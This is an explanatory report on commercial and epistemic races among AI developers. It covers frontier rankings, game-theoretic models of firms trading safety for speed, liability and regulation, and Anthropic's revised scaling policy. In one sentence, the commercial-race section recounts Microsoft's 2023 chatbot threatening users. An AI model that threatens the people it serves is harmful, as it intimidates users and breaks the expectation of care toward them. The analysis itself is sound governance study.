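# Commercial and Epistemic Races Among AI Developers, and How They Can Be Governed

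## What does it mean to say that AI developers are racing?

To say that developers of artificial intelligence (AI) are racing is to claim that they move faster, and take less care, than they would if each could count on the others to wait. Like other companies, they compete for customers, investment and skilled staff. They also compete to make discoveries, to get the credit for them, and to be the source that people believe. The leading companies, called frontier developers, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached at the time. Politicians and journalists commonly call this competition a race, and so do some of the people in it. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's AI laboratory, has warned that "race conditions" can drive reckless decisions, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, an early 2026 article.

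### Who is competing, and how close they are

The three leading developers are American. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, makes Claude, and Google makes Gemini through its laboratory, Google DeepMind. Meta and Elon Musk's company, SpaceXAI, also sell models but trail these three. The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (whose models are called Kimi), Z.ai, Alibaba and Tencent. Europe's main developer is Mistral, in Paris.

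China's field of AI developers is more crowded than America's. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American developers with a changing group of dozens in China, and notes that few people had heard of DeepSeek before its success wiped $1 trillion off the value of US technology shares in early 2025. Many Chinese developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, while the three American leaders keep their best models closed and sell access to them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average in the first months of 2026.

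AI developers rely on investors and cloud companies because training a frontier model takes more computing power than a young company can buy with its own revenue. Microsoft has backed OpenAI since 2019. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic and rent computing power to it, so Google profits from a rival it is trying to overtake. Caixin Global (2026) reported that private AI investment in the United States was $285.9 billion, citing Stanford University's 2026 AI Index.

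Governments also influence the race by buying models, testing them and trying to hold back rival countries' developers. According to the Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), US-led restrictions have cut China off from some of the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. Some writers doubt that nations are racing, but the companies plainly watch each other closely.

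The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine tests of coding, science, knowledge work and general ability into one score, its Intelligence Index. The December scores below come from *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, in which 祁 (2026), a Chinese AI entrepreneur, asks why American models have pulled ahead again. The October scores come from Artificial Analysis (2026).

| Developer | Country | Model | Score | Date |
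|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | December 2026 |
| OpenAI | US | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | December 2026 |
| Google | US | Gemini 4 Neon | 62 | December 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 47 | December 2026 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32 | October 2026 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 | 32 | October 2026 |

The order of the leading AI developers changes within weeks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 held first place on October 27, 2026. Google took first place the next day with a model available only to selected users (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026), and Anthropic regained it in November. Google's position had looked weak until the end of September. It had gone more than seven months without releasing a model above its smaller "Flash" class (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). It then released four models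 in seven weeks (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

The gap between the United States and China is harder to measure. Stanford's index had the best American model only 2.7% ahead in April 2026. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in early October. Later that month Artificial Analysis changed its test, adding harder tasks and more questions that developers cannot see in advance. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the top open-weight model, trailed the leader by 12 points on the new test, compared with 3 on the old one. A good part of the apparent American lead therefore came from the change of test. By December the gap had grown to 18 points on almost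 the same test, while Kimi's score had barely moved, so that further widening came from new American models.

Measuring the gap in months gives a steadier picture. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged in spring 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. These figures are imprecise because new models arrive in jumps. The commentator scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the estimate depends on whether the trailing model is compared with the leader's model just above it or the one just below. The three American leaders seem nearly level, and the best Chinese developers seem somewhat more than half a year behind, which is close enough for each developer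 to worry about the others.

### When competition becomes a race

Close competition is normal in business, and buyers usually gain from it. In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 on the Intelligence Index against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, at about an eighth of the cost per task ($1.27 against $10.04). Google launched its new models at half price. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) counts competition among the main sources of danger from AI, but it also grants that competition between companies can give consumers more useful products.

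A race is competition in which being first or ahead is so valuable that each competitor speeds up because the others might. A company in a race may speed up even when it sees no one overtaking it, because it cannot rule out that someone will. Whether competition takes this form, and whether that is a concern, depends on the size of the prize, how much care competitors give up for speed, and who bears the harm.

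A first-mover advantage is the lasting benefit of releasing or discovering something before rivals do. At first glance, the events of autumn 2026 are evidence against a large first-mover advantage in AI. Opus 5.5 lost first place a day after the new ranking appeared, and a lead that short cannot be worth much by itself. Customers could also get nearly the same quality for much less money.

A lead would be worth far more if it helped to produce the next lead, and in AI it might, because AI models can do AI research. In a thought experiment by Hendrycks and colleagues, a developer copies an AI researcher 10,000 times and runs the copies at 100 times human speed, which might compress decades of progress into a few months. 祁, the entrepreneur, suspects that a milder version, in which models help to improve their successors, may already be part of the reason American developers have pulled ahead.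 If that is right, half a year's lead is worth much more than half a year's sales. It is unclear how strong the effect is, but a developer can act on the possibility without being sure of it.

Competition for a large prize is dangerous when developers must trade caution for speed. They often face this trade-off, because testing a model for dangerous abilities and fixing its faults takes time, and a rival can release its model first. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the aircraft industry, where Boeing rushed out a more fuel-efficient airliner to keep up with Airbus. Inadequate testing and pilot training led to two crashes that killed 346 people.

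A race can also create externalities, which are harms or benefits that fall on people other than those who make the decisions. If criminals use an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, the patients can suffer even though they neither built nor bought the model and had no say in how long its developer tested it. When a product harms its buyers, the market and the courts can at least penalize the company, though slowly. Under pressure from imports, Ford designed its Pinto car in only 25 months and put the fuel tank where it could explode in a rear collision. A jury held the company liable, but only after people had died.

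Companies can impose externalities without racing. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Bhopal disaster of 1984, along with cases at Ford and Boeing, as a product of competitive pressure. Gas from a Union Carbide subsidiary's pesticide plant killed thousands of people after the company had cut spending on maintenance and training as its profits fell. The cost-cutting contributed to the disaster, but Union Carbide was not trying to be first at anything. Spending more on maintenance makes a company slightly less profitable, but a race adds a deadline, and a company that comes second may miss the prize altogether.

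A frontier developer would also suffer in a catastrophe, but that may not be enough to keep it careful. Researchers use formal models of races to examine why.

### Military, commercial and epistemic races

AI developers can face this pressure through ordinary business, sales to armed forces, or the contest over knowledge and belief.

In the military channel, states compete for advantage in war and intelligence, and developers supply them. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, as Axios reported, so the department still had a supplier. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement left broad room for military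 use.

A commercial race is one for customers, revenue, investment and skilled staff. Microsoft was unusually open about being in one in February 2023, when it launched an AI-powered search engine and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said, "A race starts today." In an internal email, another Microsoft executive, Sam Schillace, called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. Within weeks, the company's chatbot had threatened users. Hendrycks and colleagues, who recount the episode, also describe how the need for money draws cautious developers into the race. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and adopted a "capped-profit" structure in 2019 to raise the capital to compete with better-funded rivals. Some of its safety-minded staff left to found Anthropic, which later decided that it had to sell products too.

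The same 2023 survey helped to establish the vocabulary by distinguishing a "military AI arms race" from a "corporate AI race". The two differ mainly in what the loser stands to lose. Military leaders who see a 99 percent chance of losing a war if they hold back may accept a 10 percent chance of human extinction if they go ahead (the figures are illustrative, not estimates). A company stands to lose its market, so it is tempted to offer the first product rather than the safest. Hendrycks and colleagues describe both races as collective action problems, in which choices that make sense for each party leave everyone worse off. They name the failure to stop AI races as the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe, a judgement about the future that the industrial accidents they describe cannot establish.

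Later work treated the two races as one. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a database from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier documents into 24 kinds, one of which is "competitive dynamics". It defines this as competition "by AI developers or state-like actors" in an AI "race", in which they rapidly develop, deploy and apply AI systems "to maximize strategic or economic advantage" and so raise the risk that they "release unsafe and error-prone systems". Because the danger is part of the definition, a contest that made models safer would not count. The definition also leaves out competition over knowledge. The repository lists damage to shared knowledge separately, under misinformation, and attributes it to what AI systems generate rather than to rivalry between the companies that build them.

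This report uses "epistemic race" to mean a race over knowledge and belief. The term has no settled meaning in the literature, and the three activities it covers here are not usually called epistemic races. First, developers try to discover things before others do, whether a theorem or a better way to train models, and to get the credit. Second, they try to be the source that users trust. In the days after Anthropic's clash with the Defense Department, its app rose to the top of Apple's download chart, which suggests that a reputation for restraint can attract users. Third, developers and governments try to judge how far along their rivals are.

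A race depends on what each competitor believes about the others, so judging rivals matters even though developers aren't competing to make the best estimate. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and it soon ranked third in the world for general ability. British and American government testers examined its hacking skills in the same month, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the most recent frontier models. A rival who had seen only the ranking would have felt more hurried than one who had also read the assessment.

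The channels reinforce one another, because a published result can bring a company money and then serve as evidence that its country is winning. Z.ai, a Beijing company, is an example. Its model GLM-5.2 reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding, in which a model works through a long programming task on its own. Bloomberg Intelligence cited the Chinese advance when it asked how long American supremacy would last. Z.ai had listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a market value of $7 billion. By July 17 its value was $65 billion, according to CAISI, and it was planning a second listing in Shanghai to raise more capital. In October the state-owned China Daily presented the scores of Chinese developers as the country's progress against the United States.

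The steps are easier to document than the causes. CAISI does not attribute the rise in Z.ai's value to GLM-5.2, and investors had other reasons for optimism, since the company's revenue had doubled every year since 2022. CAISI also found that the model lagged behind the American frontier. But CAISI's evaluations also serve a national purpose. Its parent agency, the US standards agency NIST, describes CAISI as a key element in NIST's efforts to secure American leadership in AI.

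## Why would a developer that wants safety still cut it?

Suppose two firms compete for a prize worth 100, and each must choose to be careful or fast. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. A fast firm beats a careful one 80% of the time because testing slows the careful firm down, but a fast winner has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that destroys the prize. The numbers are invented, but we can use them to calculate exactly when a firm that would rather be careful will cut corners anyway.

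### Two firms and one prize

If both firms are careful, each has an even chance of winning the whole prize of 100, so each can expect 50. If only one is fast, it wins 80% of the time and keeps the prize in 80% of those cases, so it can expect 0.8 × 0.8 × 100 = 64. Its careful rival wins the other 20% of the time and can expect 20. If both are fast, each wins half the time and keeps the prize in 80% of those cases, so each can expect 40.

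Each firm does better by going fast whatever its rival does, since it gets 64 instead of 50 if the rival is careful and 40 instead of 20 if the rival is fast. Both firms therefore go fast and get 40 each, when they could have had 50 each by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the two-player form of a collective action problem. It can happen even when both firms know the odds of a disaster and would prefer that both be careful.

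In the model so far, firms lose only the prize in a disaster. A real disaster could also ruin a company's existing business, and its leaders might care about the harm to other people. Let L be each firm's additional loss from a disaster, whichever firm causes it. A developer that wants safety is then one with a large L.

| The firm is | Its rival is | Chance of disaster | The firm's expected payoff |
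|---|---|---|---|
| careful | careful | 0% | 50 |
| fast | careful | 16% | 64 − 0.16L |
| careful | fast | 16% | 20 − 0.16L |
| fast | fast | 20% | 40 − 0.2L |

Against a careful rival, going fast adds 14 to a firm's expected winnings and 16 percentage points to the chance of disaster. If the firm would lose L in a disaster, going fast is worthwhile when 0.16L is less than 14, or L is below 87.5. Against a fast rival, going fast adds 20 to the firm's expected winnings and only four percentage points to the chance of disaster, because the rival would probably have won and taken the risk anyway. Going fast is then worthwhile for any L below 500.

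Whatever its rival does, each firm does best by being fast if L is below 87.5 and by being careful if L is above 500, so above 500 the firms need no help to be careful. Between 87.5 and 500, each firm does best by copying the other. "All careful" and "all fast" are then both equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its own choice alone. So a firm can regard a disaster as four times as bad as losing the prize and still cut its testing if it expects its rival to do the same.

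The size of L determines what would help. At L = 200, two careful firms get 50 each and two fast firms get nothing. A firm that goes fast against a careful rival gets only 32, so neither firm wants to go fast if it expects the other to be careful. But a firm that is careful alone gets −12. Being careful is worth that risk if the firm thinks its rival is at least 40% likely to be careful too. At L = 100, it would have to be 89% sure. These firms need assurance that their rivals will be careful, for example from inspections or from commitments that are hard to reverse.

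Assurance does not help when firms have a small L. At L = 50, a firm that knows its rival is careful still gets more by going fast (56) than by staying careful (50). Someone has to change the payoffs, by making the prize smaller or going fast more expensive. A fine of 25 for going fast would be enough even at L = 0. Against a careful rival, a firm would then get 39 by going fast and 50 by being careful, and against a fast rival it would get 15 by going fast and 20 by being careful.

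People who disagree about AI races often disagree about which of these games is being played. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies the prisoner's dilemma as a central assumption of those who want their country to race. It disputes this assumption, arguing that supporters of racing may overestimate what their country would gain and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

The size of a catastrophe may matter less than how much one firm's restraint would reduce its likelihood. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the loss from a catastrophe enters every competitor's payoff alike and cancels out of the condition that determines when each one deploys, so even an enormous catastrophe deters nobody. The loss does not cancel in the example above, because a careful firm lowers the risk by four points even when its rival is fast. If its care made no difference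 to the risk in that case, no loss, however large, would make a firm careful against a fast rival.

### More firms and more resources

Real developers divide chips and researchers between speed and safety rather than choosing one, and there are more than two developers. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, the economists Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. The resources a firm spends on speed raise its chance of getting there first. The resources it spends on safety lower the chance of what they call doom, but delay AGI.

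In this model, splitting the industry's same total resources among more firms makes the race more dangerous. Each firm shifts a larger share of its resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and its arrival is more likely to end in doom.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches a similar result but assumes that each added developer brings its own computing power instead of taking a share of a fixed pool. The model covers a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI models and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Developers choose how much of their computing power to use to make AI more capable.

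| Number of developers | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 95% (the maximum) | 15 months | 81% |

Gan presents these figures as a scenario, not a forecast, and the direction of the effect is more robust than its size. The figures assume that a newcomer does not by itself add to the industry's total danger. When Gan instead assumes that every developer adds a fixed amount of danger, each one's research share can fall as more enter, but in the cases he calculates, total risk still rises as the number of developers grows from one to five.

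Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues also find that reaching AGI has a positive expected value for the firm that does so only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level the expected value is negative, but the firms still race. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that because the other firms are racing and a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, the firm "may as well participate" and hope to win.

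The worked example shows the same thing if L is set at 450. A fast winner can now expect 80 − 90 = −10, so even the winner expects a loss. But if the rival is fast, a fast firm gets −50, a careful one gets −52, and one that quits gets −90. Going fast is then the least bad choice, although both firms would get 50 if both were careful.

This would explain why some executives spend billions on building AI while warning that it could be catastrophic and asking for regulation. A rule that binds everyone relieves each company of the pressure to match its rivals. But the model shows only that such behaviour could be consistent, not that a particular executive is sincere. An established company might also want rules because they keep newcomers out.

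The critical number of firms also matters for policy on computing power. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. It also lowers the chance that AGI ends in doom when there are few firms, because they can do more safety work, but raises that chance when there are many. A limit on chips could therefore slow a concentrated industry and still make its eventual AGI more dangerous. Dziuda suggests combining a limit on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

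That advice is hard to follow. A regulator would need to know which side of the critical number the industry is on, which presumably depends on how large the developers think the prize and the danger are. Consolidation would also give up some of the lower prices and better products that competition brings, and give a few companies more power over a widely used technology.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see two other ways to slow the race. A government project that put safety before speed could lead private firms to be more cautious. A firm that could convincingly commit to going slowly should also see its competitors slow down. Gan is less hopeful about the second. If one of his three developers cuts its research to the level that would be best for the industry, the others cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. Risk falls by only 27% as much as it would if all three made the same cut. Small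 cuts can even make rivals speed up if the prize is small compared with what each developer would have without winning it.

### Launching now or testing first

A developer can also cut safety by launching a finished product too early. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms whose new AI products may be unsafe. In the first of two periods, each firm either launches its product or holds it back for beta testing. A firm that waits can launch in the second. A launch reveals whether the product is safe, and the firm can withdraw an unsafe one before the second period. A beta test never flags a safe product as unsafe, but it may miss an unsafe one. If 55% of products are unsafe and the test catches half of those, a product that passes still has a 38% chance of being unsafe.

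The firm that launches first keeps more than half of the later market. The two products may also share faults, because developers build most AI products on a few underlying models.

An example shows how the race starts. Suppose tests are perfect, a safe product earns 1 in each period, and an unsafe one costs its maker 1. If 55% of products are unsafe, an untested launch loses 0.10 on average (0.45 − 0.55). Two firms deciding together would both test first.

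Now suppose a firm that launches alone keeps 80% of the later market instead of half. This head start matters only if both products turn out safe, since otherwise one of them leaves the market. If the risks are independent, both are safe 20% of the time, and the head start is worth about 0.06. If the rival waits, launching is still a mistake, because the firm expects to lose 0.10 by launching early. If the rival launches, the firm would share the first period's market and expect to lose only 0.05, so launching is worth it to avoid falling behind. Both firms may therefore wait or both may launch, much as with a middling L in the worked example. Choi and colleagues describe the outcome in which both launch as a race to the bottom driven by FOMO, the fear of missing out.

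If the two products are always safe or unsafe together, both are safe 45% of the time. The head start is then worth 0.135, more than the total loss from an untested launch, so each firm launches early regardless of what the other does. The pressure to launch early grows as AI products become more alike.

Similarity can also make firms too reluctant to launch. When testing is unreliable and the products share their faults, a firm can learn about its own product without launching first, by watching what happens to its rival's. Each then waits for the other, even where both would profit from launching. When the first-mover advantage is moderate, a rising chance that the products are unsafe can turn a race to the bottom into too little entry, and eventually into no entry, which by then is the right outcome.

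The three economists measure both failures against the outcome that maximizes the firms' joint profits, which can differ from the outcome that is best for the public. If an unsafe product would do enormous public harm, and the second period counts about as much as the first, society is best off when both firms wait. So too little entry is a concern for products with ordinary faults, but hardly for those that could cause a catastrophe.

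Choi and colleagues use liability, meaning what a firm must pay when its product does harm, to align firms' interests with the public's. The right liability is D / (1 + C), where D is the total harm and C is the benefit to consumers for every 1 that the firm earns from a safe product. If consumers gain 3 for every 1 of profit, the firm receives a quarter of the total benefit and should therefore pay for a quarter of the harm. If it had to pay for all of the harm, it would hold back products that are worth the risk, and if it paid for less than a quarter, it would launch too readily.

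When two firms compete, correct liability makes their joint interest match the public's, but each can still gain at the other's expense by launching first. The economists therefore also suggest reducing the first-mover advantage, for instance by supporting open-weight models. They also see a case for regulating risky products directly, because fear of missing out can start a race even when that advantage is modest.

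All of this assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does more harm. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot on a company's own servers, but it doesn't hold for an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded. The proposal to support such models is therefore hard to reconcile with the assumption behind it.

### When regulation helps and when it harms

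Regulation does not always help when competition leads firms to cut safety. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, find that whether it helps depends on how great the danger is and how far away the prize is. They simulate 100 developers that race in pairs and tend to imitate whoever does best. Some always follow safety precautions, some never do, and some begin safely and then copy their opponent's last move. Unsafe developers work faster and save the cost of the precautions, but may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains.

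The first case is a large prize that developers can reach soon. Suppose an unsafe developer works s times as fast as a safe one, and unsafe work ends in a setback with probability p. Two unsafe developers collect the prize s times as quickly as two safe ones, but keep it with probability 1 − p. They would be better off both being safe if s(1 − p) is less than 1, or equivalently if p is greater than 1 − 1/s.

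Safe behaviour needs a higher p to spread through the population. When a safe developer meets an unsafe one, the unsafe developer takes the entire prize, which gives others a reason to imitate it. Over one race against each type of opponent, a safe developer wins half a prize in total. An unsafe developer wins one and a half prizes, s times as quickly, but keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − p. Safety therefore spreads only if p is greater than 1 − 1/(3s).

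For developers that work 50% faster by ignoring safety, the two thresholds for the chance of a setback are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers learn to be safe by themselves and regulation changes nothing. Between 33% and 78%, they end up working unsafely, which leaves them all worse off, and regulation helps. Below 33%, Han and colleagues find that unsafe work is best for the group, so regulation would do harm.

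When the prize is far off, everyday sales matter more to developers than winning, so careful developers do well. If the risk of setbacks is also low, developers may be more careful than is good for the group, and in the simulation the group does better when they are encouraged to take risks.

Policymakers should be wary of the finding that regulation can do harm, because the simulation measures social welfare by the developers' average gains. By that measure, a 30% chance of a setback is acceptable if the gains from speed make up for it. Han and colleagues extended the analysis to setbacks that hit other racers, and the thresholds for the early race stayed the same. But if setbacks also injure people who gain nothing from the race, regulation must begin to help at a lower level of risk.

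The number and variety of developers also matter. When more than two compete in each race, an unsafe one is likely to win, and regulation is needed over a wider range of risks. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) gave a few developers many more connections than the rest, and unsafe behaviour became much less common. This suggests that a regulator could influence the whole field through a well-connected minority. However, the simulated populations had at least 100 developers, and it isn't obvious that the result carries over to the handful of companies at the frontier.

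### How much depends on the assumptions

The models mostly assume one large prize (or one market to capture), a fixed trade-off between speed and safety, and little or no commercial reward for reliability. All of these assumptions can be relaxed.

AI companies earn money every day, and the lead changes hands often. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) replaces the single prize of a race with profits that continue until a disaster ends them. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate. Both are in danger whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves, meaning they go no faster than safety allows.

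The pattern from the worked example still holds. At low danger, two evenly matched firms cannot sustain restraint. At intermediate danger, racing and pacing are both equilibria. At high danger, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium. The boundaries between these levels are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety progress relative to a firm's top speed, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. In an example with a danger of 0.9, a firm that starts slightly ahead would lose only about 1.5% of its expected profits by slowing down for a while against a rival that never does, but it still prefers to race.

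So a race doesn't need a single finishing line. Gan estimates how much of the hurry comes from the prize. In his model, three racing developers finish the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a lottery awarded the prize regardless of speed, they would take 55 months and the chance would be 12%. Under a common rule that maximized their joint interests, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6%. The lottery and the common rule give different results because, without the rule, each developer counts only its own third of the danger it adds.

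The prize looks decisive in this calculation partly because Gan assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, then set the prize's sensitivity to speed to match that figure. The result also depends on how dangerous AI is. Removing the prize closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule when full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, but 69% when it carries a 25% chance. Both shares are smaller if developers first take full account of the danger they add.

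The worked example treats the trade-off between care and speed as fixed, with a careful firm losing four races out of five to a fast one. If it lost only 55% of them, a fast firm would get 44 against a careful rival, less than the 50 it would get by being careful too. Against a fast rival, a firm would get 45 by being careful and 40 by being fast. Care would then be the better choice against either rival, even at L = 0, and the dilemma would disappear. Faster testing could therefore do as much good as a fine, by helping careful firms lose fewer races.

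Better safety research may help less than expected, though, because developers can respond to it by speeding up. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if developers kept to their old pace. It falls only to 66% because they put more into capability research. Requiring every developer to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, lowers the chance to 54%, while a common rule on research with the same safety spending lowers it to 4%.

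In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, because firms that pace themselves can then grow nearly as fast as firms that race. The results differ because Gan's developers have no agreed level of safety to wait for. Better safety research may ease a race if developers let safety limit how fast they move, but intensify it if they weigh safety risks against the chance of winning.

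**A developer that wants safety may still cut it if customers don't reward reliability.** Companies that rely on AI dislike products that fail, and may pay more for ones that don't. Suppose that in the worked example L is zero and customers add a premium to the prize when a careful firm wins it. A premium above 28 makes "all careful" stable. A premium above 100, which at least doubles the prize, makes care the better choice even against a fast rival.

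*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that competition should lead AI companies to invest in preventing many kinds of accident, since safety is often hard to separate from product quality. It also argues that these companies neglect research on rare catastrophes, as the example would predict, because customers can't pay extra for protection they can't observe.

Even when faults are visible, the penalty may be too small to deter a developer from cutting safety. In the simulation by Han and colleagues, an unsafe developer that is found out loses its sales for that round. This loss matters when the prize for winning the race is far off. When the prize is close, the risk of being found out no longer affects either threshold, because a round's sales are worth so little in comparison. In one of their settings, a round's sales are worth 4, while the prize averages 100 per round.

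Rewarding reliability can even encourage firms to rush. In the launch model of Choi and colleagues, the firm that launches first gets a larger market share, partly as a reward for a product that has proved safe in use. A firm can earn that reward only by launching before its rival does.

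## Has commercial competition made AI developers less careful?

Commercial competition has led at least one leading developer to weaken its safety promises. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up a pledge to stop training models that it could not make safe enough, and cited its rivals as a reason. There is less evidence that competition has made the models themselves more dangerous, and some safety practices have spread between competitors.

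### What pushes a developer to hurry

Anthropic disclosed its finances in autumn 2026, when it applied to sell shares on the Nasdaq stock exchange. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by early November the company had signed commitments of about $895.4 billion over the next two decades, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. Revenue had grown twelvefold in a year, but the company still made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, partly because it had rented $5 billion of computing power at short notice and at higher prices. Anthropic will presumably have to pay for most of its commitments whether or not its next model is ready, so each month of extra testing delays income it needs for those payments.

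Anthropic has enough cash for now. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. That would cover about 15% of its commitments. The rest has to come from customers and future investors, and both compare its models with those of OpenAI and Google.

A stock market listing could add pressure from shareholders, though Anthropic has limited their power. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' company will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can choose a majority of the directors. Outside shareholders therefore can't force faster releases by voting. They can still sell their shares, which could lower the price, and a low price would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money and to keep staff who own shares.

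Developers can also lose business when they fall behind. Anthropic's revenue rose by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 but by only 47% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to a period when people disliked several of Anthropic's models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. The customers Anthropic had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much by September, which suggests that few had left altogether. A weaker model may mainly reduce a developer's new business, but Anthropic needs that business to pay for its computers.

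Developers compete just as hard for the few people who know how to train frontier models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

The newest pressure comes from models that help to build the next model. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to automate AI research and a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. In November Anthropic added that it might "imminently" reach its safety policy's threshold for a dramatic acceleration of progress due to AI. About two weeks later it had activated part of that policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report. Unlike the other pressures, this one gives a developer little reason to rush a launch, because it can use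 a new model for its own research while still testing the model for release. But restricting and monitoring what its models do inside the company slows that research, and outsiders can't see whether it has been careful there.

### Anthropic's broken pledge

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". The policy required stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. Anthropic described the safeguards for the nearer levels in detail but left those for the most dangerous models largely undefined.

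The February 2026 version split the policy into two parts. The first lists what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do. The second lists what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep the risk of catastrophe low, and Anthropic no longer promises to meet that standard alone.

In its announcement of the change, Anthropic (2026) listed three problems: tests were too ambiguous to convince others that a model was dangerous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone. It did not list the speed of rivals there, but in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) it attributed the change to "a collective action problem". If a careful developer paused while others went on, the company wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put it more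 bluntly, telling TIME that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Futurism reported.

Anthropic itself named competition, and the third problem in its announcement is hard to separate from that pressure. Anthropic would have had to stop for lack of a safeguard that one developer can't build alone, and stopping hurts a developer much more when nobody else stops. Still, Anthropic was removing a limit that it expected to reach later. It wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", and it promised to maintain or improve the protections against chemical and biological weapons that it had activated in May 2025. It had also always kept the right to revise the policy, and had warned in earlier versions that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments.

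Some of Anthropic's promises in the new policy depend on what its competitors do. If Anthropic has a model that can dramatically speed up AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary. In the two-firm example of the last section, a firm with a moderate fear of disaster also does best by copying its rival.

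Neither promise covers the most worrying case, in which several developers are nearly level and at least one has weak precautions. With three American companies within a few points of each other, that case is at least as plausible as the other two. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but it does not commit to it.

Outside reactions differed over whether the old promise was worth keeping. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organization GovAI preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow, but it worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, blamed the companies for the race. He told Axios that they had stalled regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if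 they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. If he is right, competition is a poor excuse, because the companies helped block rules that would have bound their rivals.

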